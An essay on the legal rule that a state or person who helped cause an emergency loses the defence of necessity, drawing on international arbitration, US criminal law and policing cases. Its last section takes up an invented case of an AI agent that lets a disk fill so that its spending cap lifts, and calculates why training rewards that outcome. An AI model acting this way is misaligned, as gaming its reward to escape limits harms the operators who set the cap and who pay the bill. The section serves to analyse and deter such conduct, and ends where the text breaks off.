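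The commentary adds that a state's contribution to the situation must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral" to count. The rule on contribution would have posed little difficulty for Britain in 1967, since Britain had not caused the tanker to run aground.

The rule applies the old principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, traces it to a 1927 judgment in which the ICJ's predecessor held that a party cannot complain of a breach that its own illegal act made unavoidable. The Commission also worried about abuse. Its classic example is Germany's 1914 occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg, when the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

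The principle is narrower than the rule because it concerns a party's own *wrong*, while Article 25 requires only that the state has *contributed* to the crisis. A state can do that through policies that were lawful and sensible at the time. Most of the disagreement between tribunals comes from this difference.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the works in 1989 and later abandoned them, citing the danger to the environment. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) the ICJ accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. It rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the dangers were neither well enough established nor imminent in 1989, and because Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The two countries were still negotiating, and the talks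 might have changed the project.

The ICJ also found that Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" the situation it complained of. According to Diamond, the court reasoned that Hungary knew of the environmental risks when it signed the treaty and had sped up the works shortly before abandoning them. He objects that the court merely inferred that Hungary knew of the risks, which Hungary disputed, and never explained how the facts met any standard of contribution.

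The objection is fair about the signature. Every state that breaks a treaty has first agreed to it, so signing can't be enough by itself to defeat a plea of necessity. Speeding up the works is better evidence against Hungary, because it increased the danger that Hungary then relied on. But the plea had already failed on other conditions, so the court didn't need to say how much contribution is too much, and its brief phrase gave later tribunals little guidance.

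### Argentina's crisis before five tribunals

Argentina fixed the peso to the dollar in the early 1990s to stop hyperinflation, and sold many public utilities to private companies. Foreign investors bought stakes in the utilities, often on terms that set tariffs in dollars. A long recession began in 1998. By December 2001 almost a quarter of the workforce was unemployed and nearly half the population was poor, according to the decision in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Dozens of people died in riots, and the president resigned. In January 2002 a new government passed an emergency law, drafted in six days, that ended dollar tariffs and froze prices.

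Investors claimed that the emergency law broke treaties protecting foreign investment. Argentina pleaded necessity, and each tribunal had to decide whether the country had contributed to its own collapse. No tribunal had to follow another's decision.

LG&E, an American energy company, lost on this point because the tribunal found it had not proved that Argentina helped cause the crisis. The tribunal also found that the government had tried to slow the crisis down, and it excused Argentina from liability for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. The decision is a weak precedent for Article 25, however, because the tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty between the United States and Argentina, and that clause does not mention a state's contribution to the emergency.

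The tribunal in *National Grid v. Argentina* (2008) took the opposite view. IISD's *Tribunal rebuffs defense of necessity in recently published award* (2009) reported that the tribunal was not convinced the crisis was caused solely by external factors. Foreign debt, fiscal policy and a rigid labour market had been under Argentina's control and had created "fertile ground" for the crisis. Almost no government could pass a test that required solely external causes, since a country's own policies nearly always affect how hard an outside shock hits. The tribunal also found, as Diamond notes, that Argentina had made the crisis worse after it began.

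The clearest conflict is between *Impregilo v. Argentina* (2011) and *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), because the two companies held shares in the same water concession near Buenos Aires. The *Impregilo* tribunal thought it common sense that a state can contribute to a crisis without intending or planning it. It was enough that the crisis resulted from the state's conduct, and Argentina had long failed to control its public finances. Amezaga (2011) reports in *Impregilo SpA v Argentine Republic ICSID Case No ARB/07/17* that Impregilo won on unfair treatment but lost its expropriation claims.

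The *Urbaser* tribunal agreed that Argentina's policies had left the economy vulnerable and that it had lacked fiscal discipline. But the award, also published by ICSID, set a much higher standard for barring the plea. Someone had to show that the government's acts were directed towards a crisis, or that it "must have known" one would result. The tribunal held that the policies of the 1990s made Argentina's difficulties worse but did not make a collapse on that scale inevitable.

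To support this, the tribunal noted that the investors had studied the country before bidding for the concession in early 2000, and reasoned that they would have foreseen the collapse if it had been foreseeable. This argument is a useful guard against hindsight. It is weaker evidence of what the government knew, because a finance ministry sees its own accounts before anyone else does, and investors whose tariffs are in dollars have less reason to worry about the peso.

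| Case | What counted as contribution | Fault needed | How far back | Burden of proof | Who won on necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LG&E* (2006) | Tribunal saw no serious evidence of any | "Fault", undefined | Not discussed | Investors | Argentina, for nearly 17 months |
| *Enron* (2007) | Domestic policies whose effects built up over time | "Fault", undefined | About ten years | Not decisive | Investors, until annulment in 2010 |
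| *National Grid* (2008) | Debt, fiscal and labour policy, and conduct during the crisis | Policies under the state's control | Several years | In effect, Argentina | Investor |
| *Impregilo* (2011) | Long failure of fiscal discipline | Any degree, even less than negligence | Several years | Not decisive | Investor |
| *Urbaser* (2016) | Only policies that actually caused the crisis | Aimed at a crisis, or "must have known" | Several years, but no causal link found | In effect, investors | Argentina, for the January 2002 measures |

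The *Impregilo* and *Urbaser* tribunals criticised Argentina's economic policies in similar terms, so the facts can hardly explain why they disagreed. They disagreed because the arbitrators chose different standards.

The burden of proof matters nearly as much, because respected economists testified on both sides about what caused the crisis, and when the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses. James Crawford, who guided the Commission's final work on the articles, wrote in 1999 that a state must justify or excuse its conduct, which suggests that Argentina should have had to show it did not contribute. The *LG&E* tribunal put the burden on the investors, and the *Urbaser* tribunal did so in effect by demanding proof of a causal link. Crawford's approach seems fairer in one respect, since the state holds the records of its own decisions, but it requires the state to prove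 a negative about years of policy.

### How much fault the rule requires

The *Enron* tribunal found that the crisis had both domestic and foreign causes, and that Argentina's contribution was substantial. It relied heavily on an economist who testified that Argentina's "misguided" policies had greatly amplified the effects of external shocks. In 2010 the annulment committee struck down the finding about Argentina's contribution. Such a committee cannot overturn an award just because it would have decided differently, but it can if the tribunal failed to apply the law. The committee said the tribunal should have found the facts, decided what "contributed" means in law, and then applied that meaning to the facts. Instead, the tribunal had skipped the second step and used an economist's opinion to answer a legal question.

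The committee then set out what "contributed" could mean. On the most literal reading, any causal link bars the plea, even if the state was blameless and could not have foreseen the result. The *Enron* tribunal had seemed to require some fault, but the committee pointed out that this leaves open how much. The plea might be barred only if the state created the emergency deliberately, or recklessness, negligence or some lesser fault might be enough. Criminal courts draw similar distinctions when a defendant has caused the danger they pleaded. The committee did not choose between these readings.

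Suppose a government guarantees all bank deposits, and ten years later a run on the banks forces it to break a loan agreement with another state.

- If any causal link is enough, it loses the plea, because the guarantee encouraged the banks to take risks.
- If negligence is required, it loses only if a careful government would have seen the danger.
- If recklessness is required, its officials must have known of the danger and carried on regardless.
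- If only deliberate conduct counts, it keeps the plea unless somebody wanted the run to happen.

A state that deliberately caused most of its own emergency would lose under all of these readings, so the legal uncertainty mainly affects states that were careless or unlucky. When an emergency is manufactured, the hard part is proving that the state manufactured it, as in Seoul.

The commentary sets its threshold by the size of the state's contribution, without reference to motive. If a finance minister who wants emergency powers starts a rumour about a bank that would have failed within a week anyway, the rumour is malicious but arguably "incidental", so the state might keep the plea. A tribunal could avoid that result by relying on the older principle that no one may profit from their own wrong, or by treating a deliberate contribution as substantial whatever its size. None of the rulings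 described here found that a state had created its emergency to escape an obligation, so none had to settle the point.

### Whether any state could satisfy the rule

In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), Sloane questioned whether Article 25 is settled customary law. When the ICJ first called necessity customary in 1997, he wrote, it cited only the Commission's draft. The Commission then relied on the ICJ's judgment to support the final text, and in 2004 the ICJ applied that text as custom. Neither body had shown in the usual way that states follow the rule. This is a serious criticism of how the law developed, but it has had little effect on the outcome of cases because the parties have often agreed that Article 25 states the law, including Hungary and Slovakia and both sides in several of the Argentine cases.

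Sloane's criticism of the non-contribution rule itself matters more in practice. In a passage Diamond quotes, he wrote that "it will be the rare case" in which a state has not contributed to its own emergency to some extent. He thought the commentary's threshold was too abstract to offer much guidance, and he would prefer tribunals to weigh the competing interests openly instead of applying a formula.

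Diamond goes further and argues that in a pandemic the rule becomes "virtually impossible" to satisfy. The International Health Regulations oblige the 194 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) to watch for outbreaks, report them and maintain the capacity to respond. The WHO itself reports that states generally fall short. During COVID-19 many governments restricted travel without good scientific support, and most of them failed to notify the WHO as the regulations require. Human rights treaties add other duties. Diamond reasons that a tribunal could treat a breach of any of these obligations as evidence that the state contributed to the emergency, especially when the obligation exists to prevent that kind of emergency.

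The argument is strongest on how far back a tribunal may look. Preparing for a pandemic takes years of passing laws, writing plans and stockpiling equipment, so a tribunal could search for an omission as far back as it liked. No tribunal has set a limit. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), another case over the emergency measures, the tribunal traced the roots of the 2001 crisis to the crisis of the 1980s. These disputes also last a long time. ICSID's *Webuild S.p.A. (formerly Salini Impregilo S.p.A.) v. Argentine Republic*, in which Argentina argued that it had not contributed to its situation of necessity, began in 2015, and the parties were asking the tribunal to correct its award in mid-2025.

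"Virtually impossible" still overstates the problem. Diamond himself counts two cases in which Argentina satisfied the non-contribution rule, *LG&E* and *Urbaser*, although he thinks both decisions are special. A state can also breach the health regulations without causing the emergency, for example by closing its border and forgetting to tell the WHO. Much depends on how a tribunal describes the situation of necessity. Very few states contributed substantially to the worldwide spread of a new virus, but a government probably did contribute substantially to a shortage of masks and hospital beds in its own country. Article 25 gives no guidance on which description to use, and no tribunal has yet tested the argument in a pandemic case.

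### Weak cyber security as contribution

The same reasoning extends to states that neglect their computer security. Suppose attackers use a server in another country to shut down a state's hospitals, and the state disables the server without that country's permission. If this infringes the other country's sovereignty, the victim state may plead necessity. The other country could reply that the victim state had left known flaws in its hospital software unfixed for years. The ICJ's phrase "by act or omission" suggests that neglect can count as contribution.

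If any causal link barred the plea, almost every victim would lose it, because successful attackers usually exploit some weakness that somebody could have fixed. The *Urbaser* standard would bar almost no victims, since officials seldom know that a particular attack is coming. Negligence is a more sensible test. A government that ignored a specific warning about its hospitals when the repair was cheap has a much weaker claim than one attacked through a flaw nobody knew about.

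One objection to counting neglect at all is that the attackers chose to attack, and leaving a window open does not make a householder the burglar. A strict rule would also make a poorly defended state's response unlawful just when it most needed to act. But the country that hosts the server may be just as innocent, and it did not choose the victim's software. Someone has to bear the loss of the damaged server, and the state that neglected its defences seems a better candidate than the host country.

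### The case for a strict rule

When the *CMS* tribunal rejected Argentina's plea, it gave the standard argument for applying the conditions strictly. It reasoned that if tribunals applied them loosely, any state could invoke necessity to escape its obligations, and the law would no longer be stable or predictable. This worry is reasonable because a government that wants to break a treaty can usually point to some crisis. But it supports strict conditions in general, and the "only way" condition already stops many weak pleas.

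The difficulty of proving motive is a better argument for a strict non-contribution rule. An arbitration tribunal cannot search officials' phones, as investigators in Seoul did, and the government it is judging is often still in office. If investors had to prove that a state wanted its crisis, a state that did want one could usually still plead necessity. Diamond accepts that a test based on consequences avoids uncertain inferences about motive, although he thinks it is too hard on states.

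A strict rule against pleading necessity mostly bars states that did nothing dishonest. Suppose that out of 1,000 pleas of necessity, 10 rest on manufactured emergencies, and that the state contributed to the emergency in 900 of the other 990. Barring the plea whenever the state contributed at all would exclude all 10 pleas based on manufactured emergencies and 900 others, so only about 1 percent of the barred pleas would involve manufacture. Requiring a substantial contribution would bar fewer of the 900, but how many fewer depends on what the arbitrators consider substantial.

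If a state loses the plea of necessity because it contributed to the emergency, its act remains a breach, so it must stop and repair the harm. In practice, however, it can usually act first and pay compensation later. Argentina kept its emergency measures in force for years, long after the *Urbaser* tribunal thought the necessity had ended. A strict rule on contribution therefore mainly determines who pays for the harm.

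The people who bear the consequences may have had no part in the decisions that contributed to the emergency. The *Enron* tribunal accepted that no single administration had caused Argentina's crisis, but held that "the State must answer as a whole". The government that took office in January 2002 was therefore answerable for policies it had inherited. If Yoon's drones had provoked an attack, and his successor had then suspended a trade agreement to cope with it, South Korea could have lost the plea of necessity because of what Yoon did. This would be harsh on the successor, but the trading partner would be even less responsible for the emergency.

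A tribunal can soften the result by excusing a state's conduct but still requiring it to pay compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether a state should compensate others for their losses when its plea succeeds. According to the commentary, a state could otherwise shift the cost of defending its own interests onto an innocent state. Hungary conceded in the Danube case that necessity would not free it from paying compensation. The *CMS* tribunal read Article 27 as requiring compensation even if it had accepted the plea. The *LG&E* tribunal, by contrast, left the investors to bear their losses for the whole period of necessity.

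If a successful plea removes the duty to pay, a small difference in the facts can greatly change what a state owes. Suppose the emergency measures cost an investor $100 million and the state's own policies account for 30 percent of the crisis. The state owes the full $100 million if the tribunal calls that contribution substantial, and nothing if it calls it incidental. A tribunal that divided the loss by contribution would award $30 million, and it could still charge the full amount to a state that had created the crisis on purpose. But arbitrators would have to put a percentage on causes that economists still dispute.

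## Judging a person who caused the need to break the law

A tribunal that judges a state mostly decides who pays for the harm, while a criminal court decides whether to punish a person. The criminal court can distinguish degrees of fault more precisely because criminal law already separates intentional, reckless and negligent crimes. American lawyers have argued for decades about defendants who helped cause the emergency that led them to break the law, and two cases show where they disagree.

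*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson 1985) describes a hypothetical case in which a man's camper van has a defective muffler. A spark from it starts a forest fire that threatens a town. To save the town, he burns somebody else's field as a firebreak. Prosecutors charge him with arson for burning the field. He pleads necessity, which American lawyers also call the "choice of evils" defence, because burning the field did less harm than it prevented.

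DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, adapted the other case from a Massachusetts prosecution that he had argued on appeal. Joe and Jane come home after drinking at several bars, and Jane ends up with a heavily bleeding head wound. She says Joe stabbed her with a broken bottle, but he says he accidentally bumped into her and she hit her head on a glass table. Joe can't find a phone and gets no help from a neighbour, so he drives her to hospital while drunk. Prosecutors charge him with assault and drunk driving, and he pleads necessity to the drunk driving. The state's highest court decided the real case in 2008 without ruling on whether a defendant who caused the injury can still use the defence.

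### Four rules

The harshest rule denies the defence to anyone who contributed to the emergency in any way. Colorado's statute, for example, requires that the situation arose "through no conduct of the actor". Under this *any-contribution rule*, the court doesn't have to decide who was to blame, but the rule excludes people who did nothing wrong, as does a literal reading of international law's non-contribution rule. The van owner would lose the defence even if no mechanic could have found the fault in his muffler. Lawyers have pointed out that a man who speeds to hospital with his pregnant wife would also lose it, because he contributed to the pregnancy.

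Many states instead use a *fault rule*, which denies the defence only to people who were to blame for the emergency. According to DeGirolami's survey, the most common version follows New York law, which requires that the situation developed through no fault of the defendant. As early as 1596, Francis Bacon wrote that people cannot rely on a necessity that their own wrong brought about. The Swiss jurist Burlamaqui objected to this idea in the eighteenth century, arguing that we would not let a man starve because he had wasted his money.

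Robinson found two weaknesses in the fault rule. First, it leaves unclear what the defendant must have been at fault about. The van owner may have been careless about the muffler without having reason to expect a spark, or he may have had reason to expect a spark but not a fire that would threaten a town. Second, the rule applies regardless of how serious the fault was. If the van owner should have repaired the muffler, he loses the whole defence, and the court convicts him of arson as if he had burned the field on purpose.

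Judges can also interpret "fault" too broadly. In *Stodghill v. State* (2005), a Mississippi man drove his girlfriend towards hospital after they had both been drinking and she developed seizure-like symptoms. The court rejected his plea on other grounds, but remarked that a fault requirement would block the defence when careless or excessive drinking leads to the emergency. DeGirolami objected that getting drunk is not in itself a crime, and that the man's drinking had not made her ill.

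The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, has a *matching rule* in section 3.02(2). A defendant who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the defence only for offences that require no more than that degree of fault. A reckless person knows of the risk, while a negligent one should have known. A negligent van owner could therefore be guilty of negligently burning the field, if the state has such an offence, but not of intentional arson. Six states use this or very similar wording.

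Section 3.02(2) doesn't mention people who create the emergency deliberately. Read literally, it lets someone who lit the forest fire on purpose keep a defence that a careless person may lose. Another section of the Code treats deliberate conduct as enough whenever negligence is enough, which might close the gap. Robinson doubted this, because the drafters would then have had no reason to list both recklessness and negligence in section 3.02(2). DeGirolami thinks courts should avoid the absurd result by extending the matching principle to deliberate creation. He found no American jurisdiction that had considered the question and allowed the defence, so the gap has probably helped few such people, if any, escape conviction. Anyone who borrows the wording for a new rule should still add deliberate creation to it, because that is the worst abuse the rule has to deal with.

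Robinson proposed a *split rule*, which allows the defence for the later act but punishes the defendant for causing the emergency. The court asks what he intended or risked when he caused it. If he lit a forest fire so that somebody would have to burn his enemy's field, he is guilty of intentionally destroying the field. If he only knew that this might happen, he is guilty of destroying it recklessly. If he was not negligent about the field, he is liable only for any offence he committed by starting the fire.

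In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2011) reaches a similar result with a different example. Alice wants to flood Ben's farm, so she blows up a dam upstream of both the farm and a town. She then saves the town by opening a valve that diverts the water onto the farm. Opening the valve is right, and it may even be her legal duty because she put the town in danger. But she is still guilty of destroying the farm, because she blew up the dam to flood it. Alexander sees no theoretical puzzle here, since a person can act wrongly at one moment and rightly at the next. He also thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to the right answer.

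| Rule | The van owner, charged with arson of the field | Joe, charged with drunk driving |
|---|---|---|
| Any contribution bars the defence | Guilty, even if nobody could have found the fault | Guilty, whether he stabbed Jane or bumped into her |
| Fault bars the defence | Guilty if he was careless about the muffler | Guilty if he was to blame for the wound |
| Fault must match the offence (Model Penal Code) | Not guilty of intentional arson if he was only careless; possibly guilty of a lesser burning offence | Probably guilty if he wounded her carelessly, since drunk driving needs little proof of fault; the text does not cover a deliberate stabbing |
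| Defence for the later act, punishment for the earlier one | Not guilty of arson; guilty of a lesser offence if he should have foreseen the loss of the field | Not guilty of drunk driving unless he was at fault about the drive when he hurt her; guilty of assault if he stabbed her |

### The case for allowing the rescue

Robinson's main argument for the split rule is that everyone except the field's owner is better off if someone builds the firebreak, no matter who lit the fire. A threat to punish the arsonist for building it might deter a few people from lighting fires, but once the fire is burning, the threat gives the arsonist a reason to let it spread.

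The argument works best for people who were careless. Suppose the van owner would get five years for burning the field to save the town if he had no defence, and ten years if he did nothing and people in the town died. If he puts the chance of deaths and a conviction at 40 percent, he can expect an average of four years in prison for doing nothing and five for saving the town. Under the matching rule or the split rule, he would face at most a short sentence for negligent damage if he burned the field, so he would do better to save the town.

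It works less well for schemers. Christopher (2011) pointed out in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes* that the split rule still convicts a schemer of destroying the field. He builds the firebreak mainly to avoid homicide charges, and he has that motive under the stricter rules too. The same is true of Joe, who might face a homicide charge if Jane bled to death, which would worry him far more than a drunk driving charge.

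The split rule makes a bigger difference to other people at the scene. If the arsonist's firebreak is unlawful, the owner of the field may lawfully stop him from building it, even if the town then burns. A neighbour who helps him may be assisting a crime. Robinson also thought it strange that two people could burn the same field side by side, for the same purpose, and only one of them be justified. If the law treats the firebreak as lawful whoever builds it, the neighbour may help and the owner may not stop him.

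Courts already reason this way in some cases. In Massachusetts in the 1930s, a sheriff failed to fill in a man's summons properly, then arrested him for not coming to court. The court held that the arrest was lawful but made the sheriff pay for the damage his earlier carelessness had caused. In New Jersey in 1951, an appeals court heard the case of a driver with a history of blackouts who had killed a pedestrian during one. The court held him responsible for having driven at all, even though he could not control the car while unconscious.

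Another scholar, George Fletcher, suggested a simpler compromise in which the defendant would keep the defence and pay compensation for the damage instead of going to prison. That would help the owner of the field, but a rich arsonist could burn his enemy's land for the price of the crop, unless prosecutors also charged him with starting the forest fire.

### The case against excusing the person who caused the danger

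According to DeGirolami, a court that accepts a necessity defence declares the defendant's conduct justified and does not merely excuse him as too frightened or confused to deserve blame. DeGirolami argues that wrongful conduct deserves punishment rather than praise. If Joe stabbed Jane, his drunken drive was an attempt to limit the results of his own crime. A court that looked only at the moment he picked up the car keys, and weighed Jane's life against the danger to other drivers, would leave out the most important fact, which is that he caused the emergency himself.

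He accepts that there is a strong argument on the other side, because denying the defence appears to penalise Joe for doing the right thing. He therefore proposes a presumption against the defence that the defendant can rebut. It applies when the defendant purposely, knowingly or recklessly committed a crime that directly caused the emergency, so mere negligence would not trigger it. The defendant can overcome it by offering some evidence of any one of these points:

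- He did not purposely, knowingly or recklessly commit such a crime.
- The crime did not directly cause the emergency.
- The harm he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm he did.

The prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that his conduct was not justified.

In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan accepts part of this view. She agrees that someone who has put others in danger has a duty to rescue them, and that people who merely do their duty may not earn praise. But she argues that if the rescue is a duty, the law has to provide a defence for it. Her reply is persuasive because a court can permit an act without admiring the person who did it. A jury could acquit Joe of drunk driving without praising him, and still convict him of stabbing Jane.

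In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A town is plainly worth more than a field, so even a deliberate arsonist could rebut DeGirolami's presumption with evidence of that. Joe's case is harder, because a drunk driver may kill somebody else on the way to hospital. The presumption therefore matters most when the harm avoided is only slightly greater than the harm done. In those cases the public loses least if the threat of punishment discourages a rescue.

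DeGirolami's approach could even be more lenient to a schemer than Robinson's. If the arsonist rebutted the presumption and the jury found the firebreak justified, the state could still punish him for the forest fire, but perhaps not for destroying the field, as he had wanted to do. Robinson would punish him for both. A drafter could combine the two approaches by permitting any rescue that clearly prevents much greater harm and making it a separate offence to create an emergency for gain.

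### Provoking an attack

The split rule works less well for self-defence. Ferzan uses an example from a Washington state judge, in which a white supremacist shouts racial abuse at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. When enraged mourners rush at him, he draws a hidden gun and kills several of them. The mourners were wrong to attack him, since words do not justify violence. Yet most people would not accept that he killed them in lawful self-defence.

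If the man shouted in order to get the chance to kill, Robinson would call the shooting justified but convict him of murder for the shouting. Ferzan finds this odd, because she thinks the shooting was the act he had no right to commit. On her account, a person who knowingly and unjustifiably risks provoking an attack forfeits the right to resist that attack with force. Someone who did not realise the danger, or who had good reason to take the risk, keeps that right. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman if she leaves her house, she may go out and defend herself, even though she knows he will probably attack.

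Ferzan mostly agrees with judging each act separately in the firebreak case. It differs from provocation because a provocateur changes his moral relationship with one particular attacker, while a fire threatens people who have no part in the quarrel. She thinks a provocateur must protect anyone else his provocation endangers. This matters for emergency powers because a leader who provokes a foreign enemy mostly puts other people at risk. If Yoon's drones had drawn a North Korean attack, then by the same reasoning he would have had to defend the population and could still have been punished for the flights.

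Alexander disagrees with Ferzan about people who only taunt. He argues that someone who answers an insult with deadly force is more to blame than the person who insulted him, so a bystander who could save only one of them should save the taunter. He judges trickery more harshly. A gunslinger who pretends to draw, so that a frightened farmer reaches for his gun, has endangered an innocent man, and if he did it to kill the farmer, he has committed intentional homicide.

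Christopher (2011) tests Robinson's rule with a similar trick. A man threatens a woman with a fake gun so that she will draw a real one, then shoots her with his own real gun. If the law treats his shot as justified, a bystander who knows the whole story is not allowed to stop him and may even have to side with him against her. Robinson did not discuss the bystander in such a case, so this consequence is Christopher's inference from the rule. Christopher concluded that the split rule gives the better answer for firebreaks, but that denying the defence seems better for contrived self-defence.

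Christopher (2017) later raised the deeper objection, in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, that the split rule appears to punish people for seeking a lawful defence. The taunt is legal, the killing in self-defence is legal, and the taunter intended to stay within the law throughout, so it is not obvious how these add up to murder. Christopher thinks the doctrine of conditional intent can solve the puzzle. It covers plans that depend on some event, such as a burglar's plan to shoot the owner if he wakes up. But he argues that even then, for many kinds of offence, the split rule fails to reach people who contrive a defence, and he prefers simply to deny them the defence.

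The objection is weaker against the arsonist in the forest. Lighting the fire was itself a crime, and Robinson pointed out that nothing justified burning the field when the fire was lit, so the arsonist set out to cause an unjustified harm. The objection is stronger when every step is legal by itself, but Robinson was willing to convict even then. In one of his examples, a man writes a letter falsely claiming to have a violent acquaintance's stolen watch, hoping to be attacked so that he can kill in self-defence. Robinson reasoned that the law often treats an otherwise innocent act as criminal because of its purpose, as when someone carries tools for a burglary.

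### Proving what the defendant had in mind

Robinson had serious doubts about whether courts could apply his own rule, which he admitted makes intention significantly harder to prove. Jurors usually infer intention from the act, so if a man aims a gun and fires, they can reasonably conclude that he meant to shoot. Under the split rule, they must decide what the defendant thought earlier about something he had not yet done. If he lit a forest fire, for example, that is poor evidence that he wanted one particular field to burn.

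Robinson considered several ways to help the prosecution prove fault. The law could presume that the defendant was at fault unless he showed otherwise, or it could require less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. But Supreme Court decisions of 1975 and 1977 require prosecutors to prove every element of an offence to the full standard, and he thought both approaches might be unconstitutional. A legislature might get around this by creating a separate offence and letting the accused prove a lack of fault as a defence, but Robinson feared jurors would find such an offence artificial and hard to apply. He ended by warning that American criminal law would remain "either unjust or unworkable" on this subject.

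DeGirolami's presumption is probably easier to reconcile with those decisions, since the defendant only has to offer some evidence and the prosecution still has to persuade the jury. It is also simpler to apply, because prosecutors must show that Joe criminally wounded Jane and that the wound made the drive necessary, but not what he was thinking about driving when he picked up the bottle.

Intent is often easier to prove against officials than against a lone defendant. A man in a forest may leave no record of what he intended, but officials who plan to provoke a foreign army must discuss it and give orders, as they did in Seoul. The split rule therefore suits officials better than the private defendants Robinson designed it for, provided that investigators can get the records.

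### Urgency that police create

Police officers in the United States normally need a warrant to search a home, but they may enter without one in an emergency, for instance to stop someone from destroying evidence. Officers can easily cause that emergency themselves, because people who hear a loud knock may flush their drugs down the toilet.

This was the issue in *Kentucky v. King* (2011). Police in Lexington had followed a suspected drug dealer into an apartment building and smelled marijuana outside a door. They banged on the door and announced themselves, then heard movement and thought evidence was being destroyed. They kicked the door in and found Hollis King with drugs, but the dealer they had followed was in a different apartment.

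Kentucky's highest court had ruled that police could not rely on an emergency if they should have foreseen that their own conduct would cause it. The Supreme Court rejected that test by eight votes to one. It held that officers may rely on the emergency as long as they did not create it by violating the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, or by threatening to violate it. The court reasoned that anyone may knock on a door, and the people inside may refuse to answer. It also rejected a test based on the officers' bad faith, because it prefers to judge searches by what officers did rather than why they did it.

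An officer who manufactures an emergency by knocking in the hope that somebody will start destroying evidence may therefore still use the authority that comes with it. This rule is more lenient than the fault rule because it ignores carelessness and bad motives as long as the earlier conduct was lawful. It is easy to apply in a hurry, and judges don't have to guess at motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought it gave police a routine way around the warrant requirement in drug cases. She pointed out that the officers could have watched the apartment while they applied for a warrant.

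King won in the end. The Supreme Court had only assumed an emergency and sent the case back. In 2012 the Kentucky court held that the prosecution had not proved one, because the noises could have been ordinary household sounds. Asking whether the emergency was real protected King after asking what caused it had not, but it would not have helped someone who really was flushing drugs away.

The Supreme Court came close to Robinson's split rule in *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017). Sheriff's deputies searching for a wanted man entered a shack without a warrant. Angel Mendez, who lived there, was holding a BB gun, and the deputies shot him and his partner. Lower courts found that the deputies reasonably believed they were in danger, but held them liable for the shooting because their unlawful entry had provoked it. The Supreme Court ruled that an earlier violation cannot turn reasonable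 force into excessive force, but that the couple could still recover damages for injuries the unlawful entry had caused. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that the entry had caused the shooting and upheld an award of about $4 million.

The split is harder to apply when an officer's earlier conduct was reckless but broke no law. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the door sill and about two seconds later began shooting, killing Barnes. The lower courts looked only at the moment of danger, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told courts to consider everything that led up to the shooting.

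The court did not decide whether or how an officer's part in creating the danger should count, because the lower courts had not addressed the question. If judges followed *Mendez*, Barnes's family would have to show that Felix violated Barnes's rights before firing. Jumping onto the car may have been a terrible decision but still lawful. A fault rule would let a court hold that decision against him, but judges would have to decide how careful an officer must be in the few seconds before a threat appears.

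## How an AI agent can cause the emergency that frees it from its limits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using software tools. Training can teach an agent to cause an emergency even if it never forms a plan to do so. A court judging a person can ask what he knew or wanted before the danger arose, but an agent may not have had any such knowledge or intent.

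### One full disk with several possible causes

In this invented case, a company's agent runs data-processing jobs on rented computers under a fixed daily spending cap. The one exception is that the cap lifts if free storage falls below 5 percent, because a full disk can crash the jobs and destroy data when nobody is awake to approve buying more space. The trigger is the storage reading, the exceptional authority is unlimited spending, and the agent is the claimant.

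One night, free storage drops to 4 percent and the cap lifts. The reading is correct, so anyone who checks only whether the emergency is real will approve the claim. The table shows three ways the disk could have filled.

| How the disk filled | What the log of that night shows | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote a clean-up script with a bug, and the script copied files instead of deleting them | The faulty script, and probably an attempt to repair it | Innocent mistake |
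| The agent saw the disk filling and did nothing | Falling readings and no response | Manufactured if the agent held back to lift the cap, otherwise neglect |
| Training had taught the agent that a full disk pays | Falling readings and no response | Manufactured in effect, perhaps without any plan |

Engineers could probably find the faulty script in the log of a single night, but they could not tell from it whether the agent ignored the readings because nobody had told it to manage storage or because training had rewarded it for letting the disk fill. They could learn more by running the agent many times with the exception switched off, so that a full disk brings no extra money. If the agent clears the disk in those runs but lets it fill when the exception is on, the exception is affecting its behavior. Finding no difference would prove less, because an ingrained habit might continue even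 with the exception off.

### Why the reward favours a full disk

Suppose the company trains the agent with a reward of only one point per finished job. If the agent clears space in time, it finishes 95 jobs in a run. If it lets the disk fill, the jobs slow down and it finishes only 60 before the cap lifts. It can then rent as many computers as it likes, and it finishes another 80. The total is 140, so the agent earns 45 more points by letting the emergency happen. The score does not include the extra bill or any lost data.

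The earlier condition for manufactured emergencies applies here too: manufacture pays when the gain G exceeds the cost k plus the expected penalty qF. The gain is the 80 jobs that the agent finishes after the cap lifts. The cost is the 35 jobs it gives up while the disk fills, which is 95 minus 60. If reviewers trace the cause to the agent 30 percent of the time, letting the disk fill pays as long as

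80 > 35 + 0.3F.

Only a penalty above 150 points removes the advantage of letting the disk fill, and that is more than the agent can earn in a whole run. If reviewers traced the cause only 10 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 450. At the original tracing rate, a penalty above 70 would be enough if reviewers also took back the 80 points whenever they traced the cause. Taking back the points alone would not be enough, because the agent would still average 116 points by letting the disk fill.

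The penalty also has to be part of the score during training. A penalty that the company announces afterwards does not change what the agent has already learned, although a capable agent that reads about it may take it into account.

### Why no intention is needed

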